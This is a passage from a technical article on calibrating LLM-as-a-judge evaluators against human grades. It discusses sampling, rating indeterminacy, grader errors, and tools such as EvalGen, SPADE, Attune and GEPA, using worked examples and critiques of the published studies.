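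With random samples, the results varied widely between trials. A random sample of 16 medical notes contains about five bad ones on average, but three or seven would not be unusual, and the number affects which assertions look best. The three methods that use scores led to better alignment than random sampling. Alternating, which EvalGen uses to try to get a balanced mix of good and bad outputs, was not consistently better than the other two. Ten trials provide less evidence here than they normally would, because each score-based method picked the same 16 outputs every time. In effect, Shankar and colleagues tested each of these methods once per task, on two tasks with unusually many failures.

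A team also can't estimate how common failures are from a sample chosen to find them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the team grades the 100 with the highest scores and finds 30 bad ones. The failure rate is 30% in this sample but 5% overall. Coverage measured on the sample will also look too high. Outputs get high scores because assertions fail them, so the 20 bad outputs outside the sample are probably the ones that the assertions tend to miss.

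A team can correct for this if it samples at random within groups. It might grade 50 of the 100 high-scoring outputs and find 15 bad ones, then grade 50 of the other 900 and find one. Weighting each rate by its group's share of all outputs gives an estimated failure rate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%, although 16% of the graded outputs were bad. The estimate is still imprecise because the larger group's rate is based on a single bad output. It is simpler to use one sample to find failures and a separate random sample to measure how common they are.

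### When more than one grade is reasonable

Some outputs have no single correct grade. A sarcastic reply, for example, can be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a careful grader may find both readings fair. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most grading forms hide it because they use forced choice, which makes the grader pick one rating. The alternative is to collect response sets, in which graders mark every rating they consider reasonable. For the sarcastic reply, a grader could then mark "toxic", "not toxic" or both.

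Guerdan and colleagues describe the relation between the two kinds of grades with a short equation:

O = Fθ

Here θ (theta) is the share of people with each response set, O is the share who pick each option under forced choice, and F gives the probability that a person with a given response set picks each option. The full model also has a term for careless mistakes, which the following invented example leaves out.

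Imagine that 25% of people find only "toxic" reasonable, 35% find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 40% accept both. When people who accept both have to choose, a quarter of them pick "toxic" and three quarters pick "not toxic". The forced-choice results are then:

- "toxic": 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.35
- "not toxic": 0 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.65

Nobody can work out the response sets from these results without knowing F. Infinitely many other populations would produce the same 35% and 65%, including one in which 35% accept only "toxic", 65% accept only "not toxic", and nobody accepts both. In that population, only 35% of people accept "toxic" as a reasonable label, compared with 65% in the example. A website that hides replies when at least half of its users could reasonably call them toxic should therefore hide the reply in the example but leave it up for the other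 population.

Forced choice can also make the wrong judge look best. The table compares the people in the example with two judges that grade the same reply many times:

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Picks "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 35% | 40% | 35% | 65% |
| Judge A | 25% | 35% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Judge B | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

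Judge A accepts the same ratings as people do, but when it accepts both and must choose one, it picks "toxic" three quarters of the time. Judge B never accepts both, but its forced choices match people's exactly. A team that compares forced choices would therefore prefer Judge B, which would leave up a reply that the website should hide. Guerdan and colleagues recommend instead comparing how often people and the judge accept each rating, then summing the squared differences. People accept "toxic" in 65% of cases and "not toxic" in 75%, so the total is 0 for Judge A and 0.30² + 0.10² = 0.10 for Judge B.

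Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They prompted the judges for both forced choices and response sets. They then measured how well each judge decided which outputs to filter out and estimated the share of outputs with a certain property. Judges selected by standard forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets.

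The judges resolved doubtful cases very differently. When judges answered "no" to whether a summary was fluent, the chance that they would also have accepted "yes" ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on this task by one of the forced-choice measures, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

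The main weakness of the experiment is that no people gave response sets. The existing data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the missing sets. They tried a range of probabilities, taken from the judges, that a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. The figure of 31% therefore depends on assumptions about people, and it is a maximum. Their model also assumes that everyone torn between the same options on the same output has the same chance of picking a given option, which is unlikely when some graders are stricter than others. But the problem arises whenever people and models resolve doubt differently, and the models differ so much from one another that they can't all resolve it as people do.

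The best remedy is to tell graders what to do when they are in doubt. A form can include a "maybe" option, with an instruction to choose it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. A team with its own product can also set a rule for doubtful cases, such as "if in doubt, fail", that both the graders and the LLM judge can follow. Response sets require more thought, but they are worth using when the team wants to know how many readings its users would accept.

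A team that already has forced-choice grades doesn't have to start again. In the experiment, 100 pairs of forced choices and response sets were enough to estimate F and choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If the team can't collect those pairs, comparing the distribution of people's votes with that of the judge's repeated verdicts often works better than comparing majority verdicts, which is another reason to keep every grader's vote.

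### How human grades go wrong

Graders also make mistakes on outputs that are not ambiguous. Oliveira and colleagues had three evaluators grade answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. In the first round, the evaluators scored answers to ten prompts on named criteria from 1 to 5 and explained their scores. The second round used seven prompts and a form that asked questions without naming the criteria. In the third round, the evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about errors in the answers to six prompts, some of which asked about things that did not exist. Two other researchers graded the same answers before looking at the evaluators' work.

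The evaluators tended to reward long, dense answers with many references, regardless of the references' quality. When the chatbots explained what bus passengers can claim after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386. Oliveira and colleagues found that the length and the many references made Gemini's answer look more valid than it was, and the evaluators did not always object. Evaluators could also fault short answers that were complete. One prompt asked for the public health problem that had marred the 2024 Olympics, and an evaluator complained that the answer named only one.

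Although the criteria were separate, the evaluators confused correctness with depth and relevance with consistency, and their scores sometimes contradicted their own explanations. They seem to have reduced the long list of criteria to a few general impressions, much as Sadler's university markers did. They also disagreed sharply with one another. When they scored the relevance of an answer about how to reach a meeting on time, one gave the lowest score because the answer contained no actual train schedule, another made a similar complaint but gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest score without comment.

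In the third round, the researchers made up a UNESCO charter on AI education and asked about changes to it. Gemini correctly replied that the charter did not exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported the contradiction.

The study shows what can happen, but not how often. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and Oliveira and colleagues report no effect sizes. They also changed the prompts and the grading forms at the same time, so differences between rounds could have come from tired graders, new prompts or a new form. They never varied the length of an answer while keeping its content the same, so they can't separate a preference for long answers from a preference for the additional information in them.

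Still, mistakes of this kind would be especially harmful in a set of reference grades. If graders reward references without opening them, a judge that does the same will agree closely with the graders, and the problem won't show up in the agreement figures. Graders can reduce the risk by checking facts and references first. A team can also test the graders by planting a few outputs with known faults, like the invented charter, among the real ones and counting how many of the faults the graders catch.

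## Refining criteria and grading together

If grading changes people's criteria, a team that finishes its rubric before grading will have to redo part of it. Several research groups have therefore built tools that let people alternate between grading and refining their criteria. A user reads some outputs, corrects the criteria, sees how the judge's verdicts change and reads more outputs. EvalGen (2024) starts with suggested criteria and looks for checks that match the user's grades, while Attune (2026) starts by comparing records and draws the criteria from the comparisons.

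### Two early tools

In *EvalLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) first interviewed eight people who design prompts for applications. All eight judged outputs by hand, usually one to three at a time, and five described adding criteria after seeing the outputs. Their tool, EvalLM, lets users write criteria in ordinary language and has GPT-4 compare the outputs of two prompts on each criterion. GPT-4 also reviews the criteria and may suggest making one more specific, merging two that overlap, or splitting one that covers too much. One user accepted a suggestion to replace "Engagingness" with "Simplicity" and "Creativity".

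Twelve people used EvalLM for one task and, for another, a version without GPT-4's verdicts and suggestions. With the full version, they changed their criteria more often (23 times on average, compared with 13) and evaluated twice as many outputs. They also reached similar satisfaction with their prompts after trying fewer prompt versions (5.0 on average, compared with 8.4). Kim and colleagues report this as a 59% reduction, but it is a 41% reduction based on the averages.

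Participants rated their criteria as clearer with GPT-4's help. But on average they had used its suggestions to revise 79% of their final criteria, so some of the new wording may reflect GPT-4's standards more than their own. EvalLM can compare GPT-4's verdicts with a user's, but Shankar and colleagues point out that the user study did not cover this function. The study therefore can't show whether the revised criteria brought GPT-4's grading closer to the participants' own.

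In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) watched eight data scientists and engineers use the tool EvaluLLM to find the best model for writing news headlines. The user types criteria into an empty box, and an LLM judge compares the models' headlines in pairs. The user can then pick the best headlines without knowing which model wrote them, and the tool calculates how often user and judge agree. One participant struggled because he had to define his criteria before seeing any headlines. Another found it hard even to "figure out what it means for a title to be good".

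Participants wanted to revise their criteria over several rounds on a small part of the data before paying for a full run. They also wanted to see immediately how closely the judge agreed with them. These interviews covered one task at one company and don't show whether meeting these requests improves a judge. Later tools support this approach. With *EvalAssist* (2025), for example, users refine criteria on test cases and then download code that applies them to a larger dataset.

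### EvalGen step by step

EvalGen is an extension of ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. The user starts with a prompt and a set of outputs and goes through five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests pass-or-fail criteria. The user edits, deletes and adds criteria, and decides whether code or an LLM should check each one. Users can also grade at least five outputs before they see any suggestions.
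2. GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for each criterion. EvalGen runs each candidate on all the outputs as soon as it is ready and discards code that crashes.
3. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs instead of waiting.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, as long as its false failure rate stays below a limit.
5. A report card shows how well each assertion matches the grades, along with the coverage and false failure rate of the whole set. The user can then run the assertions on all the outputs, look through the results and start another round.

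Writing several candidates makes it more likely that at least one works. GPT-4 sometimes writes faulty code, and two judge prompts that look equally sensible can behave differently. The user doesn't have to predict which is better, because the grades decide. EvalGen measures the match with its alignment score, which as a formula is

alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

where C is coverage and F is the false failure rate.

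The formula has a weakness when EvalGen applies it to one criterion at a time. The grades cover whole outputs, so each assertion loses coverage for every bad output it passes, even if the output is bad for a reason that has nothing to do with the criterion. Suppose that a user grades 16 product descriptions and rejects eight, two of them because they exceed the limit of 300 words. The prompt asked for "around 200 words, no more than 300", and GPT-4 has written one candidate for each number:

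| Candidate | Bad outputs failed | Good outputs failed | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 300 words | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.40 |
| Limit of 200 words | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.73 |

The first candidate applies the criterion perfectly, but EvalGen would choose the second, which happens to catch descriptions with other faults. Asking graders which criterion each bad output failed would prevent this.

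The formula printed for the scores that EvalGen uses to flag doubtful outputs contains a mistake. It reads

σ(e) = Σ selectivity(f) × f(e)

where selectivity is an assertion's pass rate, and f(e) is 1 if output e passes and 0 if it fails. The formula therefore adds up the pass rates of the assertions that an output *passes*, while the surrounding text requires those that it fails. Replacing f(e) with 1 − f(e) corrects this.

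If three assertions have pass rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, an output that passes all three should score 0, but the printed formula gives it 2.35, the highest possible score. An output that fails only the first should score 0.95 but gets 1.40. The printed formula always ranks outputs in the reverse of the intended order. This would do little harm in EvalGen, which alternates between the two ends of the ranking, but a team that copied the formula to find likely failures would start with its best outputs.

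EvalGen supports changing criteria less well than its purpose suggests. A user who notices a missing criterion while grading has to wait until all the candidates have run, go past the report card and begin a new round. GPT-4 also does not see the grades when it writes the candidates, so if every candidate misreads a criterion in the same way, as happened with the hashtag rule in the tweet study, more grading will not correct the error.

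### SPADE and the problem of combining assertions

To test EvalGen, its creators compared it with SPADE, an earlier system by several of the same researchers. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) observed in *SPADE* that developers record many of their standards in the prompt as they revise it. For example, if a movie service's recommendations mention a user's ethnicity, the developer adds an instruction not to mention it. SPADE gives GPT-4 each of these edits and asks it first for criteria and then for functions that check them, without requiring anyone to write or approve the criteria.

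This produces many assertions, including 106 that SPADE generated for an outfit-suggestion tool whose prompt had gone through 16 versions. Keeping every assertion that looks accurate by itself rejects too many good outputs, because false failures add up. If ten assertions each wrongly fail a different 5% of the good outputs, together they fail half of them. The researchers tried this filter on nine applications, limiting each assertion's false failure rate to 25%. The resulting sets failed 32% of good outputs on average, and 88% for the outfit tool.

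SPADE instead evaluates the assertions as a set. It uses integer programming, which optimizes whole-number choices under given limits, to mark each assertion 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). It looks for the smallest set with enough coverage and few enough false failures. In the nine tests, the set had to catch at least 60% of the bad outputs and fail at most 25% of the good ones.

Choosing the smallest set can leave too few assertions. For an application that wrote welcome emails, a single assertion caught every bad example but would miss any new kind of failure. A second version of SPADE therefore also tries to keep assertions that could catch failures that don't appear in the examples, and uses GPT-4 to identify redundant ones. Averaged over the nine applications, this version kept 42% of the candidates, compared with 56% for the simple filter. Its false failure rate was 10% and its coverage 93%.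 These figures come from the same graded examples that SPADE used to choose the assertions, so its results on new outputs would probably be worse.

### EvalGen against SPADE

Shankar and colleagues ran both systems on the medical notes and product descriptions. SPADE worked without human criteria but received all the human grades. For EvalGen, the researchers wrote the criteria themselves and supplied only 16 grades per task. They set the limit on false failures at 10% for both systems, then raised it to 40% for the product descriptions because SPADE could not find an acceptable set at 10%.

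| | Descriptions: EvalGen | Descriptions: SPADE | Notes: EvalGen | Notes: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage (C) | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| False failure rate (F) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alignment | 66% | 54% | 48% | 48% |

For EvalGen on the product descriptions, the formula gives 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.66. EvalGen's assertions caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions, and SPADE's caught 24. Each set also rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones, so more than a third of the descriptions EvalGen's set rejected were good.

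On the medical notes, both systems caught only 9 of the 27 bad outputs, far too few for a check meant to protect patients' privacy. A missing criterion is unlikely to be the reason, because personal information was a common fault in the notes and EvalGen had an LLM-based assertion for it. The prompt counted age and gender as personal information, but the judge may have used the usual meaning and passed notes with phrases such as "a 45-year-old woman". Shankar and colleagues do not analyze the misses, so this is a guess.

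The authors attribute EvalGen's better result on the product descriptions to human involvement in choosing the criteria. That may be right, but the test can't isolate this effect, because two of the authors had graded all the outputs and the authors also wrote EvalGen's criteria. Their four criteria covered the common faults in the descriptions, which were negative remarks and excessive length. A user who has just started grading would not know the typical faults so well.

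The two systems also select assertions differently. EvalGen keeps the best match for each criterion, while SPADE looks for a small set that covers all its criteria and stays within its limits. Even where their criteria overlapped, the assertions differed in quality. To detect negative remarks, one of SPADE's assertions searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen's asked an LLM whether the description was entirely positive. This difference alone could explain much of the gap in coverage. Giving both systems the same criteria, or applying EvalGen's selection method to SPADE's criteria, would have separated these effects.

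EvalGen did well with few grades. Shankar and colleagues gave SPADE every grade they later used to score it, but gave EvalGen less than a fifth of them. However, EvalGen outperformed SPADE on only one of two tasks, and they report a single comparison for each.

### How Attune works

Chopra and colleagues built Attune to score a collection of records, such as essays, job applications or a model's outputs. They argue that a judge reading one record at a time can't compare it with the others, so it may give very different records the same score. The user gives Attune a short task description and a scale, such as 1 to 4 for injury severity, but no criteria.

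Attune first has GPT-4.1 compare records in pairs, pick a winner or declare a tie for each pair, and list its reasons. Attune chooses enough pairs to connect all the records, directly or through others, and then adds more at random. Chopra and colleagues describe the total as 25% of all possible pairs, but their formula, n(n + 1)/4 for n records, gives about half. For 500 records, 25% would be about 31,000 comparisons, and the formula gives about 63,000. An ordinary judge would need 500 calls to score each record once.

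GPT-4.1 then merges the reasons into a list of criteria. Each is answered with either yes or no (e.g. whether a patient is unresponsive) or a whole number (e.g. how many relevant examples an essay contains). The model checks every record against every criterion.

Next, Attune uses integer programming to turn the comparisons into scores. A winner should score higher than the record it beat, and tied records should score the same. LLM judges can be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so there may be no set of scores that fits every comparison. The program therefore looks for the scores with the lowest total penalty. Contradicting a win adds 1 to the penalty and contradicting a tie adds 2, because a tie rules out a preference in either direction.

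Finally, Attune looks for combinations of criteria that are more common at one score than at the others and presents them as rules. For the injured patients, one rule might be that those with slow capillary refill and an altered mental state receive a certain score.

Although the interface presents the criteria and rules as the scoring logic, the initial scores come from the comparisons alone. Chopra and colleagues warn that an LLM's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its verdicts. According to their description of the algorithm, adding a criterion doesn't change any score until the user gives an instruction that depends on it. But when the user deletes a criterion, Attune discards every comparison whose reasons mention it.

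Users correct the scores by adding constraints to the program. They can drag a record to a score, limit it to a range, or edit a rule so that every matching record gets a certain score. The program must satisfy these constraints even if they contradict the comparisons. Users can also request a distribution of scores, which the program doesn't have to match exactly. If they write an instruction in the chat window, an LLM translates it into these actions and shows the plan for approval.

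Correcting a record is therefore certain to have an effect, but editing a judge's prompt may not. The simpler tool in Chopra and colleagues' preliminary study rewrote the prompt after each request and scored everything again. One practitioner wanted a local change, but all the scores changed. Another got a different distribution of scores from the same prompt.

### An example with three records

Suppose that Attune scores three product descriptions from 1 to 3. The model prefers A to B and B to C, but declares a tie between A and C. No scores can satisfy all three verdicts. These are some of the possibilities:

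| A | B | C | Contradicted verdicts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | A ties with C | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | A beats B, B beats C | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | B beats C | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | B beats C | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | A beats B | 1 |

The lowest possible penalty is 1, and it is reached by the six sets of scores in which A and C are equal and B is different. The program ranks all six equally, even though B is the worst description in some and the best in others.

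Now the user drags A to 3. The lowest penalty is still 1, but to achieve it the program has to give C a 3 as well and B a 1 or a 2. This one correction has determined the score of C, which the user may not have read. If the user then reads C, finds it poor and drags it to 1, the program can no longer keep A and C tied. The lowest penalty is now 2, which the program achieves by giving B a 2, so A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1.

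Corrections spread through the comparisons in this way, which saves work unless the comparisons are unsound and spread errors instead. The example also shows that comparisons provide little information about how high the scores should be. The sets 3, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 2 have the same penalty, so Attune needs some input from the user to determine whether a good description deserves a 2 or a 3.

### Attune's test against GEPA

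Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with GEPA, a program that improves a prompt by having an LLM examine its mistakes. They used 86 descriptions of injured patients (scored 1 to 4), 500 student essays (1 to 6) and 500 products that a shop might show for one search query (0 to 2). Experts had already scored all the records. Each system received one of three kinds of help: one correctly scored example for each point on the scale, the true distribution of the scores, or written scoring rules. The table gives the percentage of records whose scores exactly matched the experts' scores. For the case without help, it compares Attune with a simple handwritten prompt instead of GEPA.

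| | No help | Examples | True distribution | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients: prompt** | 36 | 46 | 44 | 78 |
| **Patients: Attune** | 60 | 63 | 58 | 86 |
| **Essays: prompt** | 12 | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| **Essays: Attune** | 18 | 43 | 61 | 58 |
| **Products: prompt** | 54 | 54 | 52 | 56 |
| **Products: Attune** | 56 | 57 | 64 | 62 |

Attune was more accurate than the prompt in all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 24 percentage points. Chopra and colleagues conclude that it also makes better use of feedback. Attune improved more than the prompt with every kind of help for the essays and products, but it improved less each time for the patients, where its accuracy fell slightly when it was given the true distribution. Its lead for the patients was largest before either system received any help.

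Some of these figures are less impressive than they look, because 52% of the essays in the distribution the researchers supplied had a score of 4. Giving every essay a 4 would therefore be right more often than Attune with examples (43%) or any of the prompts, although it would not distinguish between essays.

In the test with examples, Attune had to give each example its correct score, and the researchers do not say whether they excluded these examples when they calculated accuracy. For the essays, the six examples among 500 records could account for at most 1.2 points of the 25-point gain. For the patients, the four examples make up 4.7% of the records, so they could account for much or all of the 3-point gain. A fair test would exclude records the user has corrected and measure how much the corrections improved the scores of the others.

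Rules also fix scores, but in a more general way, so it is reasonable to count the records they match if nobody used the true scores to write them. However, the two systems did not receive quite the same help. GEPA started from the datasets' own scoring guidelines, while the researchers translated those guidelines by hand into Attune's criteria. The guidelines reserve the highest score for patients who are unlikely to survive, but Attune's criteria gave it to patients who were unresponsive, which is much easier to check. This translation may have contributed to Attune's lead.

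The distribution was especially useful for the essays, where it raised Attune's accuracy from 18% to 61%. It contains no information about any single essay, and assigning the same distribution of scores at random would be right only about 36% of the time. Attune must therefore have put many essays in roughly the right order but scored them too high or too low. In practice, people rarely know the true distribution. To estimate it, they would have to grade a random sample, and they could also use those grades in other ways. A target makes more sense when the user chooses the distribution, as when an employer has ten interview slots to fill. In the later user study, some participants objected to setting a target for injured patients, whose condition does not depend on how many severe cases the user expects.

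The results may also depend on the model. Chopra and colleagues had four models, from the small Qwen 3.5 2B to Claude Opus 4.7, compare the same pairs from samples of up to 100 records. The average kappa between two models' final scores was 0.48 for the products, 0.41 for the patients and only 0.18 for the essays. The criteria were more stable, as 91% of them were also found by at least one other model.

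### Eight experts use Attune

The eight experts in Chopra and colleagues' user study worked on records from their own fields. An emergency surgeon and a healthcare compliance specialist scored injured patients, a real estate attorney scored leases, three teaching assistants scored essays, and two specialists in AI evaluation scored movie recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control at 4.0 on average.

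Most participants began by reading a few records at different scores and checking whether the criteria captured what they noticed. They then combined several kinds of correction. The attorney found a lease with a $100,000 daily penalty, told the chat assistant to give all such leases a 1, and accepted the rule it proposed. A teaching assistant dragged the best essay to 9 on a ten-point scale to show what a top score should mean. Participants said that seeing the plan before Attune changed the scores made the changes predictable.

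The surgeon and one of the teaching assistants disagreed about how to combine criteria. The surgeon wanted rules with several levels of conditions, because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. The teaching assistant wanted to add and subtract points, such as two points for a personal reflection and minus one for each grammatical error. Attune's rules list conditions that must all hold, which didn't fully suit either of them. Even when experts agree on a list of criteria, a tool can misrepresent their standards by combining the criteria incorrectly.

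The study gives a good picture of how people use such a tool but little evidence that the final scores were right. It did not compare Attune with another tool, and participants rated the results themselves. Attune lets users record their own scores for some records and calculates its accuracy on them, but participants scored only three to eight records each. They often chose records because they disagreed with Attune, so the sample was not representative. If a user also drags those records to the right scores, Attune's accuracy on them rises to 100% even if every other score stays wrong. Users therefore need to keep the records they correct separate from those they use to check the result.

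Attune's scores also apply only to the records it has compared. To grade next month's outputs, a team would have to run new comparisons or turn the criteria and rules into instructions for an ordinary judge. Chopra and colleagues have not yet tested how well the rules work on new records.

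## Fitting the judge's instructions to human grades automatically

A team that grades new outputs every day needs a judge with written instructions. Once people have graded some outputs, a program can search for instructions that reproduce their grades, which researchers call prompt optimization. The program tries different wordings or examples, checks how closely the judge's verdicts match the human grades, and keeps the versions that match best. It can try far more versions than a person would, but it fits the grades it was given, including any that the graders would now change.

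### AutoCalibrate

AutoCalibrate, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, is an early example. Many judges at the time received only a scale, such as 1 to 5, without any description of what earned each score. AutoCalibrate infers the missing criteria from a "golden set" of outputs that experts have scored:

1. GPT-4 reads a few of the scored outputs and writes down criteria that would explain the scores. The program repeats this with different random samples. For news summaries, it used 4 to 12 at a time and collected about 60 drafts for each quality, such as fluency.
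2. GPT-4 scores the golden set with each draft, and the program keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts'.
3. GPT-4 sees up to four outputs on which its scores were far from the experts' and revises the draft. The program then picks the draft or revision with the highest correlation.

In one revision of the fluency criteria, GPT-4 added that a summary should have the right format and not be a list of bullet points. The Spearman correlation between the judge and the experts, which is 1 when they rank the outputs in the same order, rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

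Liu, Yang and colleagues compared AutoCalibrate with GPT-4 given the same prompt without criteria. AutoCalibrate raised the average correlation with human grades from 0.58 to 0.64 on one set of news summaries, from 0.49 to 0.53 on another, from 0.34 to 0.38 on sentences generated from data, and from 0.64 to 0.70 on checks of factual consistency. In ten comparisons that also included a version without step 3, about two-thirds of the gain came from the first two steps.

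These results mainly show that a judge needs criteria, because the researchers compared AutoCalibrate with a GPT-4 prompt that had none. G-Eval, an earlier method that gives GPT-4 criteria and evaluation steps, is a stronger baseline. It reached 0.51 on the second set of summaries, just below AutoCalibrate's 0.53, although the gap was wider for factual consistency (0.61 and 0.70). The researchers also chose the final criteria by how well the resulting scores correlated with the human grades in the golden set, and they mention no separate test set, so some of the gain may not carry over to new outputs.

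AutoCalibrate treats the experts' scores as final, so it has no step in which an expert reviews a disagreement and decides that the judge was right. But the criteria it produces are ordinary text, and Liu, Yang and colleagues point out that people can edit them if their preferences change.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Newer programs let a language model study the judge's mistakes over many rounds. A widely used one is GEPA, the program that Chopra and colleagues compared with Attune. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed *GEPA* for any system that runs on prompts. To use it for a judge, a team splits its graded outputs into a group for finding mistakes and a group for comparing prompts. GEPA then works like this:

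1. The judge grades the comparison group with a simple starting prompt.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and has the judge grade a small batch from the other group.
3. A language model receives the prompt, the judge's reasoning and verdicts, and the human grades. It works out which instructions led to the mistakes and writes a new prompt.
4. The judge grades the same batch again with the new prompt. If the score has not improved, GEPA discards the prompt.
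5. If it has improved, the judge grades the comparison group with it, and the prompt joins the pool.
6. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget, then returns the prompt with the best average score on the comparison group.

In step 3, the model can also read graders' comments, so it doesn't have to infer the reasons for their grades. For example, if people failed a medical note that the judge had passed, the model can use a comment such as "age and gender count as personal information" to add that rule to the prompt.

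For judges that score on a scale, the team has to decide how much credit to give a score that is close to the human's. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) divided the difference between the judge's and the physician's scores by the highest possible score, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 0 to 5, a judge that gives a 3 where the physician gave a 4 earns 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The researchers also kept all answers about the same medical case in the same group, because a prompt could otherwise look good by fitting details of cases already used to develop it.

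GEPA doesn't always pick the best prompt in step 2. Suppose that three prompts have graded five medical notes, where 1 means that the verdict matched the human grade:

| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Note 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Prompt B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Prompt C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

GEPA ignores prompt B, because prompt A does at least as well on every note and better on one. It keeps prompt C, which is the only one to get notes 4 and 5 right. Prompt A is among the best on three notes and prompt C on two, so GEPA picks A with a probability of 60% and C with 40%. If A is good at spotting names and C at spotting ages, improving C may produce a rule that a program that improved only A would never find. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points,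 compared with 6.1 points for always improving the best prompt.

The same method can preserve mistakes in human grades. If the grade for note 5 is wrong, a prompt can stay in the pool just because it reproduces that grade. The final choice depends on the average over all notes, which limits the damage, but the prompt's descendants may keep an instruction that came from the wrong grade.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including math problems and questions that require several searches. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, a program that optimizes both instructions and examples, raised it to 58.7. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 9.6 points and needed about 3,900 runs of the system on average. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, gained 3.7 points with 24,000 runs. However, none of the six tasks was grading, and all had answers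 or rules that software could check, which are more reliable targets than human grades.

### Instructions, examples or training

A program can also put a few graded outputs into the prompt as examples instead of rewriting the instructions. *AltRA-Test* (2026) compares both methods on grading tasks. Six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters graded online comments for hate speech. Their average agreement with people was 0.30 with a plain prompt, 0.33 after GEPA rewrote it, and 0.41 with examples, while people's agreement with one another was 0.53. When the same models judged who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts, the averages were 0.07, 0.07 and 0.09, so neither method produced a usable judge. Larger Gemini and GPT models agreed better with people even with the plain prompt, and examples hardly changed their results. The comparison did not include GEPA for these models.

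Examples therefore helped small models more than rewritten instructions did, the opposite of what Agrawal and colleagues found on their tasks. Examples may have helped more because they can convey a standard that nobody has managed to put into words. But instructions have practical advantages. GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's, which makes each verdict cheaper, and a rule is easier to review than a few examples that may be alike in several ways.

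Neither method needs a very large number of grades. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that optimizing judges' prompts with 250 labeled examples consistently raised precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct. More examples brought only modest further gains.

A team that can run an open model on its own computers can also train the judge. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) did this with soft prompts in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. A language model turns each piece of text it receives into a vector, a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors that come before the text's vectors and do not correspond to any words. Training adjusts these extra vectors until the model is more likely to give the score that people gave, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The researchers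 used 32 vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so they trained about 131,000 numbers, compared with the 8 billion in the model.

They trained four small models on 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. On 1,941 other replies, the soft prompts improved every model's agreement with people on all three qualities. The smallest Qwen model's agreement on toxicity rose from −0.75 to 0.74, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, and the version used here also accounts for how far apart two scores are.

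A value of −0.75 means the untrained judge was much worse than chance. Some of the models gave nearly every reply the same low score, and Llama 3.1 8B partly read the scale backward. Replacing the short rubric with the longer guideline the human raters used raised the larger Qwen model's agreement on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76. Soft prompts did better still, but a team that sees such low agreement should check the wording of its scale before it trains anything.

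With soft prompts, the larger Qwen model also agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. The comparison favors Qwen, because the GPT models received only the short rubric and no graded examples. Janusko and colleagues also trained each soft prompt from two starting points and reported the one that did better on the test set. Repeated runs with the larger Qwen model gave very similar results, so choosing the better one probably made little difference for that model.

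The soft prompts for toxicity also improved all four models on ToxiGen, a collection of statements unrelated to shopping, where the best alpha was 0.62. The judges had therefore learned something about toxicity in general, not just the habits of one group of raters.

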